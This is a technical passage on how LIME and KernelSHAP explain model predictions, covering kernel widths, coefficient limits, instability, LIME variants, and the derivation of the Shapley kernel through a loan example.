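A kernel width that gives q = 3/4 is much narrower than the one LIME uses for tables. The library's default is 0.75√d, and the largest possible distance between two masks is √d, when the sample differs from the instance in every bin. Such a sample has the weight

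exp(−d / (2 × 0.75² × d)) = exp(−1/1.125) ≈ 0.41

whatever the number of columns. The nearest possible sample thus counts only about 2.4 times as much as the farthest.

Published descriptions of the default width differ. Garreau and von Luxburg print it as √(0.75d), which would give the farthest sample a weight of 0.51. Hugging Face's copy of the source code computes `np.sqrt(training_data.shape[1]) * .75`, which is 0.75√d, and the documentation gives the same formula. For ten columns, the code's width is 2.37 and the printed one is 2.74. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorems hold for any positive width, so the discrepancy doesn't affect them.

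Weights between 0.41 and 1 can do little to correct the sampling, which favours distant rows. With ten numeric columns, about 8% of the samples match the applicant's bins in at least five columns, and after weighting they make up about 10% of the total weight. The applicant's own row makes up about 0.04% of the total weight.

We can calculate the effect on the loan example if we assume that its approval probabilities also hold for LIME's table samples. LIME's sampler switches each numeric column on in about a quarter of samples, whereas each feature is on in half of the eight masks used above. With three columns and the default width, the samples in which a given numeric column is on carry about 31% of the total weight, so q ≈ 0.31. The coefficients are then 0.16 for income, 0.06 for debt and 0.20 for payment history. Debt appears almost irrelevant, even though removing it from this application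 would lower the approval probability by 0.20. To reach q = 3/4 with the same sampler, the user would have to reduce the width from 1.30 to about 0.48.

Software built on LIME can make the neighbourhood wider still. The toolkit DIANNA wraps LIME's table explainer and sets the default width to 25, according to its *Source code for lime_tabular*. LIME uses the same default for text, but there the code multiplies distances by 100. It doesn't do this for distances between table masks, so with ten columns, a sample that differs from the applicant in every bin still has a weight of 0.99. The fit is then practically unweighted, and only the applicant's bins make the explanation local.

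## What LIME's coefficients measure and why they change

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same prediction give slightly different coefficients. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for these values for tables with numeric columns. The formula shows what a coefficient measures and helps explain why LIME's explanations change with its settings and with small changes to the instance.

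### The value a coefficient settles at

The formula assumes that the model's output is bounded, as a probability always is, that the instance lies within the range of the training rows, and that the fit uses no ridge penalty. Let p be the number of bins per column, four by default. If the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally, the coefficient of feature j settles at

w_j = p/(p − 1) × (mean output with feature j in the instance's bin − overall mean output)

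Both means are averages over the samples LIME generates, not real data. The overall mean includes the samples inside the instance's bin, and the factor p/(p − 1) corrects for this. So a coefficient is the mean output of the samples inside the bin minus the mean output of those outside it. The general formula for narrower kernels is longer, but it reduces to the same difference with weighted means.

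Suppose a model outputs 1 when income exceeds its median and 0 otherwise, and an applicant's income is in the top quarter. The output is always 1 when income is in the applicant's bin, and the overall mean is 1/2, so the coefficient is 4/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 2/3.

The coefficient is below 1, even though income alone decides the outcome, because one of the three bins that count as "off" also lies above the median. A third of the samples with income switched off therefore still get a 1. With two bins the coefficient would be 1, and with ten bins it would be 0.56. Its size thus depends partly on the number of bins, which has nothing to do with the model.

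The theorem also gives a number of samples that guarantees a result close to the formula, but this bound is far too cautious to be useful in practice. For ten columns and four bins it exceeds 10¹⁶, while LIME draws 5,000. But when Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on linear models with ten and twenty columns, the coefficients clustered around the predicted values.

### What LIME returns for models we already understand

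Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on simple models because, if a method can't explain a model people already understand, there is no reason to trust it on a deep network. LIME passed some of these tests.

LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, for example, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Linearity also means that a small change to the model's outputs can't change the explanation much. With ten columns and the default width, if two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, their lists of coefficients are at most about 0.14 apart in Euclidean distance.

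Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME samples each column independently, so for an unused column, the mean output is the same inside and outside the bin. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a model of wine quality that ignored six of its columns. However, a model can still use a feature whose coefficient is zero, as linear models show.

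For a linear model, LIME's coefficient is the model's own coefficient multiplied by a factor. The factor is the average value of the feature in the instance's bin minus the average over the other bins. Suppose that a bank's model adds 0.002 to the approval probability for every 1,000 of income, and that the sampled incomes have the following averages in the four bins:

| Income bin | Average in this bin | Average of the other three bins | LIME's coefficient |
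|---|---|---|---|
| up to 30,000 | 22,000 | 74,667 | −0.105 |
| 30,000 to 45,000 | 38,000 | 69,333 | −0.063 |
| 45,000 to 70,000 | 56,000 | 63,333 | −0.015 |
| above 70,000 | 130,000 | 38,667 | +0.183 |

The applicant in the loan example earns 52,000, which is above the median, and in this model more income always helps. Income still gets a slightly negative coefficient, because the very high incomes in the top bin pull up the average of the other bins. The coefficient is correct as a comparison with those bins, but it doesn't mean that a higher income would hurt the application.

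The factor can also be exactly zero, and then the feature disappears from the explanation however strongly the model relies on it. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, each with values spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance near the middle of every range. LIME's coefficients were clearly non-zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five. This happened because the instance now fell in the central bin of every feature, where the average value equals the average across the other four bins.

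Tree-like models, which divide the feature space into rectangles and give each rectangle one output, cause a different problem. Suppose a model outputs 1 only for people with top-quarter income and lowest-quarter debt. An applicant with top-quarter income and top-quarter debt gets 0, and a small change to either figure doesn't alter that. With a very wide kernel, LIME still gives income a coefficient of 0.25, because a quarter of the samples in the applicant's income bin have lowest-quarter debt and get a 1.

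Garreau and von Luxburg consider such coefficients artefacts, because the model is flat around the instance. They found the same pattern in a regression tree with a single bump, where instances far from the bump still had a large coefficient for the column in which they shared its bin. The 0.25 arguably describes the model's behaviour across the table, since a high income is half of what the model requires, but it does not describe the model's behaviour close to the applicant. The effect fades as the number of columns grows, because an instance is less likely to share most of its bins with any given rectangle.

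### Text and images

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that a word's coefficient depends on the model's mean output when the word is present, compared with the mean output when other words are present. Comparing samples with and without the word would be misleading. LIME deletes few words from some samples and many from others, so samples that keep a given word also tend to keep more of the other words.

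They checked the theory on a small rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a very wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, the other two words about 0.2 each, and the rest nearly zero. In 100 runs with the default settings on a review of 35 distinct words, LIME also gave high coefficients to the three words in the rule and near-zero ones to the others.

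For a linear model on TF-IDF scores, the result is

w_j ≈ 1.36 × (the model's weight for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value in the document)

A word with a weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.30 therefore gets a coefficient of about 0.82, although it contributes only 0.60 to the model's output. The extra factor of 1.36 comes from the rescaling of TF-IDF scores, which rise by about 22% on average for the words that LIME leaves in. The factor is the same for all words, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Mardaoui and Garreau derived it for a very wide kernel, but it also matched LIME's output at the default width.

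For images, a patch's coefficient under a wide kernel is the mean output with the patch visible minus the mean output with it covered. If the model is linear in the pixels, this equals each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its fill colour, summed over the patch. Garreau and Mardaoui used this result to connect LIME with integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a reference image by the average slope of the output along a straight path between the two images.

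For 1,000 images per model, they summed the integrated gradients over each patch and compared the five highest-scoring patches with LIME's. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Model | Images | Overlap of the top five patches |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | small (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 |
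| 12-layer network | small (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | photographs | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | photographs | 0.35 |
| Random choice, for comparison | | 0.05 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three patches out of five. For simple networks, LIME uses 1,000 queries to find roughly what 20 gradient computations would find. For large networks the two methods agree only in part. For random forests, LIME's results have no connection to the gradients, because a forest's output changes in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

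### Changes from random sampling

The formulas give averages over many runs, but a user normally sees only one run. With four bins and equal weights, the standard deviation of a table coefficient across runs is roughly s/√(3n/16), where n is the number of samples and s is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. If s is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.0065 for 5,000 samples and 0.02 for 500.

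That is small for a coefficient of 0.30, but it can change the order of two similar coefficients. If their true values are 0.050 and 0.045, LIME will put them in the wrong order in about three runs out of ten. In those runs, a list of features cut off between them will include the wrong one of the two.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times per instance and counted how often it selected each feature. The selections varied more for some models and instances than for others. For a classifier that distinguished electronics posts from cryptography posts with 92% accuracy, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run on one document, but on another it mostly selected words unrelated to either topic.

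Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age. They treated this consistency as a reason to trust the explanations, but it shows only that LIME drew enough samples. It is weak evidence that the explanations are right, because every run uses the same bins, kernel and sampling rule and so repeats any error they cause.

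Their experiment with artificial data illustrates the difference. They divided data with eight features into six regions by the first few features, and only three features determined the class within each region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the regions and missed the ones that determined the class there, and more runs or samples would not have corrected this.

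### Changes from the kernel width

Changing the kernel width changes the values the coefficients converge to, so they depend on the width even with unlimited samples. In the loan example of the previous section, the score for debt doubled as the kernel narrowed, while the score for payment history stayed the same. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula explains this difference, because the width cancels out of every coefficient when the model is a sum of separate effects, one per column. For tabular data, the width therefore affects the coefficients only through interactions between columns.

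An interaction can even reverse the sign. Suppose that feature A lowers the output by 0.10 when feature B is off and raises it by 0.10 when B is on. LIME's coefficient for A is then

w_A = −0.10 + 0.20q

where q is, as before, the share of the total weight on samples with a given feature on. With three numeric columns and the default settings, q is about 0.31 and the coefficient is −0.04. With a kernel narrow enough for q = 3/4, it is +0.05. Both numbers correctly average A's effect, but over different mixtures of samples, and at q = 1/2 the feature vanishes.

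Such reversals also occur in practice. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in a document against the kernel width. It was negative at a width of about 10 in the library's units and positive above 20. The default is 25, so a user who narrowed the kernel to about 10 to get a more local explanation would see the coefficient become negative. Garreau and von Luxburg found a reversal for one column of the wine data.

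An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), gives a more extreme case. The model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, LIME gave the first two features coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, and at a width of 0.53 the second coefficient was zero. This analysis used a simplified version of LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from the instance. The library's weights depend only on how many features fall in a different bin from the instance's. With those weights, the width can't reduce to zero the coefficient of a feature that a linear model uses, although the choice of bins still can.

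Researchers disagree about how wide the kernel should be. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width for tabular data and find the default satisfactory, because narrow kernels give noisy coefficients that the ridge penalty shrinks. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) object that the default is too wide to count as local. Both points are sound, because widening the kernel makes the coefficients more stable but also makes them describe the table as a whole rather than the instance.

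Zhang and colleagues saw the second half of this trade-off when they reduced the spread of LIME's samples to a tenth in one of their artificial regions. LIME then picked out the three features that mattered there. Unlike a user with a real model, the researchers knew in advance which features to look for.

### Changes from small moves of the instance

For tabular data, the theory predicts that the explanation stays the same, apart from sampling noise, while every feature stays in its bin, and can jump when a feature crosses a bin edge. In the income table above, raising income from 46,000 to 69,000 leaves the coefficient at −0.015, but raising it further to 71,000 changes the coefficient to +0.183. The model is linear, so this jump comes from LIME's bin edge at 70,000.

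All instances in the same bins share one surrogate and get the same output from it, so the surrogate can't match the model's probability for each of them. If the exact values matter, users can choose more, narrower bins or turn binning off.

In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a little random noise to each instance to test how much small changes affect the explanation. They explained both versions and compared the two lists of the five most important features. Across six datasets and three types of neural network, LIME's average Jaccard index was 0.878. The two lists always contained the same features in four of the eighteen combinations of dataset and network, but the index was only 0.311 for a simple network on Covertype, a dataset about forest types. LIME draws new samples for the second explanation, so these figures presumably also include sampling noise.

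### Remedies that keep the linear surrogate

The simplest way to reduce sampling noise is to draw more samples, but halving the noise takes four times as many calls to the classifier. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but doesn't reduce the noise, since another seed would still give a different answer.

S-LIME decides how many samples to draw while it runs. Before adding a feature to the explanation, it tests whether the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than chance would produce, and if not, it draws more samples. This limits the extra sampling to cases where the top candidates are hard to separate, but the user can't know the total number of samples in advance. For the two coefficients of 0.050 and 0.045 above, getting the order right in 95% of runs would take about 46,000 samples. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists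 more than a dozen variants of LIME with their limitations, and notes that S-LIME's benefit can vary with the type of model.

BayLIME replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the samples with prior beliefs about the coefficients. If a coefficient is 0.04 based on the samples and 0.10 in the prior, and the two have equal weight, the result is 0.07. The prior doesn't vary between runs, so the explanation varies less. LIME's ridge penalty works like a weak prior centred on zero, whereas BayLIME's prior can come from other knowledge, such as a different explanation method. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos warn that a wrong prior biases the result, so the explanation may be stable but wrong.

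GLIME builds the neighbourhood weights into the sampling, so every sample counts fully. LIME draws samples from everywhere and then gives the distant ones little weight, which wastes most of them if the kernel is narrow. For a table with a kernel width of 0.5, switching each column on in 71% of the samples instead of 25% gives the same weighted mixture. The fit estimates the same coefficients with much less noise. GLIME still uses a linear surrogate, and the user still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

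In tests by Khadka and colleagues, GLIME raised the average overlap between lists only from 0.878 to 0.903, and its surrogate fitted no better than LIME's. Large gains were unlikely if the kernel was as wide as LIME's default for tables, because the weights would then be nearly equal and moving them into the sampling would change little.

More realistic samples can make explanations worse in some respects. CALIME estimates causal relations between the columns from a reference dataset and generates samples that respect them. Its surrogates fitted better than LIME's in the same tests. However, its average overlap was only 0.435, and an explanation took 50 to 65 seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

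### Remedies that change what the explanation describes

ABLE, the method that Khadka and colleagues propose, samples around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It works in three steps:

1. **Draw neighbours.** ABLE adds a little noise to the instance to create 150 nearby points.
2. **Bracket the boundary.** For each point, it searches for a small change that flips the predicted class, and then for a small change that flips it back. This yields a pair of points just on either side of the boundary.
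3. **Fit a linear classifier.** ABLE trains a logistic regression to separate the two sides, and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

Three of ABLE's four variants search with the model's gradients, so they don't work on a black box. The fourth uses only queries.

| Method | Overlap of top-five lists | Fit of the surrogate (R²) | Seconds per explanation, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.878 | 0.502 | 0.11 |
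| GLIME | 0.903 | 0.502 | 0.15 |
| ABLE, queries only | 0.901 | 0.831 | 2.12 |
| ABLE, one gradient step | 0.932 | 0.880 | 0.12 |
| ABLE, repeated gradient steps | 0.915 | 0.906 | 1.37 |

For a true black box, ABLE is therefore no more stable than GLIME and takes about fourteen times as long. Its advantage in R² is large, but Khadka and colleagues tested each method's surrogate on points from that method's own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood is small, and most smooth models are nearly linear over a short distance, so part of the advantage may come from an easier test.

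For the applicant with an approval probability of 0.80, ABLE's coefficients describe what separates approval from rejection among borderline applicants, who may be quite unlike this one. The coefficients are useful to someone who wants to know how the decision could change, but they don't explain why the probability is 0.80.

Shrestha and colleagues' HF-LIME changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It draws samples from a ball around the instance, with distances that follow the kernel, and fits a piecewise linear model. This surrogate combines hinge terms like max(0, income − 50,000), which is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. It can follow a bend in the classifier's output that a single straight line would miss.

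Over five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of the gain comes from the sampling, since LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same ball sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, had already reduced the error by 47%. The comparison also favors HF-LIME and LEMON over LIME, because the test points came from the kind of ball in which those two methods had trained. HF-LIME didn't always have the lowest error. For a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width, its error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

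Shrestha and colleagues also call HF-LIME more stable, but they measured how much the error varied between instances, not whether a second run would give the same explanation. HF-LIME's explanations also give the reader more to take in, because a feature can have several hinge terms, each with its own threshold and slope, and some terms can involve two features.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples and convert it into a small neural network that makes the same splits. They then soften the splits, so that the output changes gradually around a threshold, and adjust them all together to reduce the weighted error. An ordinary tree chooses its splits one at a time and can't revise the early ones. On several tabular datasets, the neural trees matched the black-box models more closely than LIME's usual surrogates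 did, but they needed more computation.

Unlike LIME's linear surrogate, a tree can represent interactions. In the loan example, it could show that debt matters only once income is known. But the explanation is then a path of rules, with no single score for debt to compare with the score for payment history.

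## KernelSHAP's objective: weights that return Shapley values

LIME's score for debt in the loan example depended on the kernel width, which LIME has no rule for choosing. KernelSHAP has no such setting. Lundberg and Lee started from properties they thought any set of attributions should have, noted that Shapley values have them, and worked out the weights under which a linear regression returns those values.

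### The Shapley value of a feature

A feature's Shapley value, as defined earlier, is its average added contribution over all orders in which one can switch the features on:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The sum runs over all d! orders, and P is the set of features that come before i in the order. The loan example has three features, so there are six orders. The table shows how much each feature adds in each order.

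| Order | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Payment history (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.10** | **0.20** |

Each row adds up to 0.50 because the steps always lead from 0.30 to 0.80, so the averages also add up to 0.50. The interaction of 0.20 between income and debt goes to whichever comes second. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.10 on average. In general, the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the features involved.

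Many orders repeat the same comparison. In both of the orders that begin with income, for example, income's step goes from nothing known to income known. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the formula that collects these repeats:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(d−1, |S|)

Here the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For income, the sets are none, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, so

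φ_A = 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.20

The Shapley formula averages a feature's contributions within each set size and then averages over the sizes. All sizes count equally, although there are far more medium-sized sets than very small or very large ones. With 21 features, the empty set counts as much towards a feature's score as all 184,756 sets of ten other features together.

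### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties.

**Local accuracy.** The base value and the attributions add up to the model's output for the instance:

v(all) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, with φ₀ = v(none)

Game theorists call this property efficiency. LIME's surrogate can violate it, as it did in the loan example when it gave 0.7875 instead of 0.80.

**Missingness** requires that a feature the instance lacks get an attribution of zero. If x′ is the instance's own mask, then x′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0. This matters only when the feature list includes features the instance doesn't have, as when the features are all the words in a dictionary and the instance is one review. Usually every entry of x′ is 1, so the property adds no constraint.

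**Consistency.** Suppose a second model has the value function v′. If

v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S,

then φ′ᵢ ≥ φᵢ. In words, if a feature contributes at least as much in the second model whatever else is known, its score there must be at least as high. It follows that a feature with the same contributions in both models must get the same score in both.

Local accuracy is easy to achieve without consistency. In the loan example, scaling the drops from removing each feature alone (0.30, 0.20 and 0.20) so that they add up to 0.50 gives income a score of 0.214. If the bank changes its model so that payment history adds 0.10 instead of 0.20, income contributes exactly what it did before. But the drops are now 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the total to explain is 0.40, so income's scaled score falls to 0.200, even though its Shapley value is 0.20 in both models.

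Lundberg and Lee's first theorem states that, for a given way of turning masks into inputs, only the Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem rests on earlier game theory. Shapley's original proof used four axioms, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list as efficiency, symmetry, dummy player and linearity. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same difference to every set of other features. The dummy-player axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the output, and linearity means that a feature's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each. In 1985, Peyton Young proved that monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency, can replace the dummy-player and linearity axioms.

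### The missing symmetry condition

Young's theorem still needs symmetry. Lundberg and Lee included it in their 2016 workshop paper but dropped it in 2017, claiming that consistency implies it. Aaron Fisher's comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* and van Batenburg's 2025 thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* both show that this is wrong.

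The counterexample is a rule that scores each feature by its step in one fixed order, say A, B, C. For the loan application, this gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. The steps always add up to the right total, and a feature's step can't shrink if all its contributions stay the same or grow. The rule therefore has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but its scores aren't the Shapley values.

It lacks symmetry. In van Batenburg's example, a model outputs 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, but adding them in a fixed order gives the first 1 and the second 2, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.5. According to Fisher, the mistake in the proof is swapping the names of two features on the assumption that names don't matter.

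Adding symmetry to the list of properties repairs the theorem. Shapley values satisfy symmetry, so the error doesn't affect the numbers that KernelSHAP computes. The 2017 paper also prints the wrong weights in its subset formula, as the published errata acknowledge, and this could affect anyone who programs the formula. For the full set of features, the printed weights include the factorial of −1, which is undefined.

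### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee's second theorem connects these values to LIME. It keeps LIME's objective and additive surrogate g, and specifies the remaining choices:

- Complexity penalty: Ω(g) = 0
- Loss: the weighted sum of squared errors, as in LIME
- Weight of a mask with s features on: π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

With these choices, the coefficients of the best-fitting surrogate are the Shapley values. The objective has no penalty, so every feature gets a score. However, software may select features when it estimates the values from a sample of masks.

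For s = 0 and s = d, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on these two masks would make the loss infinite, so the surrogate has to match them exactly:

φ₀ = v(none) and φ₀ + Σ φᵢ = v(all)

The infinite weights stand for two constraints that together make up local accuracy. A program can impose these constraints directly, without using infinite numbers, by setting φ₀ to v(none), writing one of the other coefficients as whatever is left of the total, and fitting the rest.

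For four features, the weights are as follows.

| Features on | Number of masks | Weight of each mask | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite (constraint) | |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite (constraint) | |

The ratio of the weights near the extremes to those in the middle grows quickly with d. For ten features, a mask with one feature on has a weight of 1/10 and a mask with five on has a weight of 1/700. For twenty features, a mask with one on has a weight of 1/20 and a mask with ten on has a weight of about one millionth.

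Another way of writing the same weight makes this pattern easier to understand:

π(z) = 1 / [d · C(d − 2, s − 1)]

To decide whether feature i deserves a higher score than feature k, we compare the outputs for masks with i on and k off to the outputs for masks with k on and i off. There are C(d − 2, s − 1) masks of size s with i on and k off, since the other s − 1 features must come from the remaining d − 2. Multiplying this number by the weight of each mask gives 1/d for every size, so each size contributes equally to the comparison, as in the subset formula. A very small or very large mask has a larger weight because fewer masks of its size share that 1/d. At s = 1, the only mask with i on and k off is i alone, and at s = d − 1, it is the mask with everything on except k.

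### Why the regression works

A reviewer for NeurIPS, where Lundberg and Lee presented their paper, called the supplement's proof of this result incomplete. Van Batenburg gives a full proof, which solves the regression by inverting a matrix. The shorter argument below begins the same way but compares the features in pairs.

1. **Eliminate one coefficient.** The first constraint fixes φ₀. The second gives the coefficient of some feature k as φ_k = v(all) − v(none) − (the sum of the other coefficients). If φᵢ now rises by a small amount, φ_k falls by the same amount. The surrogate's output changes only for masks that keep exactly one of the two features.

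2. **Write the normal equations.** These are the conditions for the smallest loss, and one gets them by setting the derivative with respect to each free coefficient to zero. For φᵢ the result is

   Σ π(z) (zᵢ − z_k) (v(z) − g(z)) = 0

The sum runs over all masks except the empty and the full one. The factor zᵢ − z_k is 1 if i is on and k is off, −1 if k is on and i is off, and 0 otherwise. The weighted errors must therefore have the same sum over the masks where the factor is 1 as over those where it is −1.

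3. **Use symmetry.** The weight depends only on how many features are on. Swapping i and k turns one group into the other without changing any weights, so every other feature is on for the same total weight in both groups. Its coefficient cancels, as does φ₀, and only φᵢ and φ_k remain. Each group has d − 1 possible sizes with a total weight of 1/d each, which makes (d − 1)/d. Hence

   ((d − 1)/d) · (φᵢ − φ_k) = Σ π(z) (zᵢ − z_k) v(z)

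4. **Add up over all k.** The choice of k was arbitrary, so this equation holds for every pair. Add the equations for all k other than i. On the right, a mask of size s with i on appears once for each of the d − s features that are off. A mask with i off appears with a minus sign, once for each of the s features that are on. On the left, the differences φᵢ − φ_k add up to dφᵢ − (v(all) − v(none)). Dividing by d − 1 gives

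   φᵢ = (v(all) − v(none))/d + Σ [(d − s) π(z)/(d − 1)] v(z) − Σ [s π(z)/(d − 1)] v(z)

   where the first sum runs over masks with i on and the second over masks with i off.

5. **Insert the kernel.** The first bracket becomes 1/[d · C(d − 1, s − 1)], which is the weight that the subset formula gives to the output with i added. The second becomes 1/[d · C(d − 1, s)], the weight it gives to the output without i. The term in front supplies the full and the empty set, and the result is the subset formula.

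The solution is unique, because the differences between the coefficients and their total determine all of them.

The first three steps would work for any positive weights that depend only on how many features are on. Only the value of the total weight in step 3 depends on which of these weights are used. With other weights of this kind, the constraint would still make the scores add up correctly, but the differences between the scores would change, so they would generally not be the Shapley values.

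### The loan example as a regression

With d = 3, the weight is 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 for masks with one or two features on, so all six intermediate masks count equally. The factor (d − 1)/d is 2/3.

To compare income with debt, we need the masks that keep exactly one of them. The outputs with income on and debt off are 0.40 (A) and 0.60 (A, C), a total of 1.00. With debt on and income off they are 0.30 (B) and 0.50 (B, C), a total of 0.80. Therefore

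2/3 × (φ_A − φ_B) = 1/3 × (1.00 − 0.80), so φ_A − φ_B = 0.10

For income and payment history, the outputs are 0.40 and 0.60 on one side and 0.50 and 0.50 on the other. Both pairs sum to 1.00, so φ_A = φ_C. The three coefficients must sum to 0.50, so the only solution is 0.20 for income, 0.10 for debt and 0.20 for payment history. These are the averages over the six orders.

| Known features | Classifier | KernelSHAP's surrogate | Error |
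|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B, C | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The surrogate matches the first and last rows by construction, but it is 0.10 too high whenever exactly one of income and debt is known, because that feature's score includes half of an interaction that needs both. Local accuracy therefore doesn't show that the surrogate fits well. KernelSHAP's scores always add up to the model's output for the instance, even if the surrogate is badly wrong for every other mask.

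### Earlier least-squares forms

The regression is almost thirty years older than KernelSHAP. Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988), in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form*, approximated a cooperative game by an additive one. According to *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016), they solved the problem for non-negative weights in general and showed that one choice of weights yields the Shapley value. Other researchers later used the same approach to derive other values. Lundberg and Lee, who say in a footnote that they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper, added the link to LIME.

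The regression can also be viewed geometrically, with the 2^d values of v as the coordinates of a single point. The additive surrogates that satisfy the two constraints form a flat surface in the same space, and the regression finds the point on this surface nearest to v, with distances weighted by the Shapley kernel. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this picture to explain PolySHAP, a newer method that adds interaction terms to the regression. PolySHAP first projects v onto a larger surface that contains the flat one, which doesn't change the Shapley values.

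### LIME's kernel and the Shapley kernel compared

LIME's weights fall with distance from the instance, whereas the Shapley kernel weights nearly empty and nearly complete inputs equally. The table below compares the weights for a text of ten distinct words. Both columns are scaled so that a mask that keeps nine words has weight 1, and LIME's column uses the default kernel width.

| Words kept | LIME's kernel | Shapley kernel |
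|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

KernelSHAP is thus local only in that it explains one prediction. An input with only one word left is about as far from the instance as possible, but it has the same weight as an input with only one word missing.

If all masks, including the empty and the full one, have equal weight and there are no constraints, the regression returns the Banzhaf value, a quantity known from the study of voting power:

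ψᵢ = (1/2^(d−1)) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is the unweighted average of a feature's contributions over all sets of other features. Covert and colleagues prove the result by showing that the loss's derivatives are zero at these values. They credit Hammer and Holzman (1992) with an earlier analysis. However, *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) points out that the 1992 result covers only games whose output is 0 or 1 and never falls when a player joins.

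*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that the two extremes from the loan example hold in general for the library's default kernel without a ridge penalty. LIME's coefficients approach the Banzhaf values as the kernel widens, and they approach the drops in the prediction from removing each feature alone as the kernel narrows.

In the loan example, the Banzhaf values are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20, the same as the Shapley values. The two typically agree when features interact only in pairs, because both assign half of each interaction to each feature in the pair. The constants still differ, at 0.25 in the unweighted regression and 0.30 in KernelSHAP.

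Banzhaf and Shapley values no longer agree when three features interact. Take a model that outputs 1 if all three features are on and 0 otherwise. A feature changes the output only if the other two are already on. Only one of the four subsets of the other two features contains both, so the feature's Banzhaf value is 1/4. In a random ordering of all three, the feature comes last one time in three, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

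| Regression | Score of each feature | Constant | Surrogate's output for the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Banzhaf) | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Very narrow LIME kernel | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley kernel | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

For an interaction among m features, each feature gets 1/2^(m−1) with equal weights and 1/m with the Shapley kernel. This explains why, in the earlier image experiment, a shape's total score fell as it covered more superpixels. With Shapley values, the total would remain 1 however the segmentation divided the shape.

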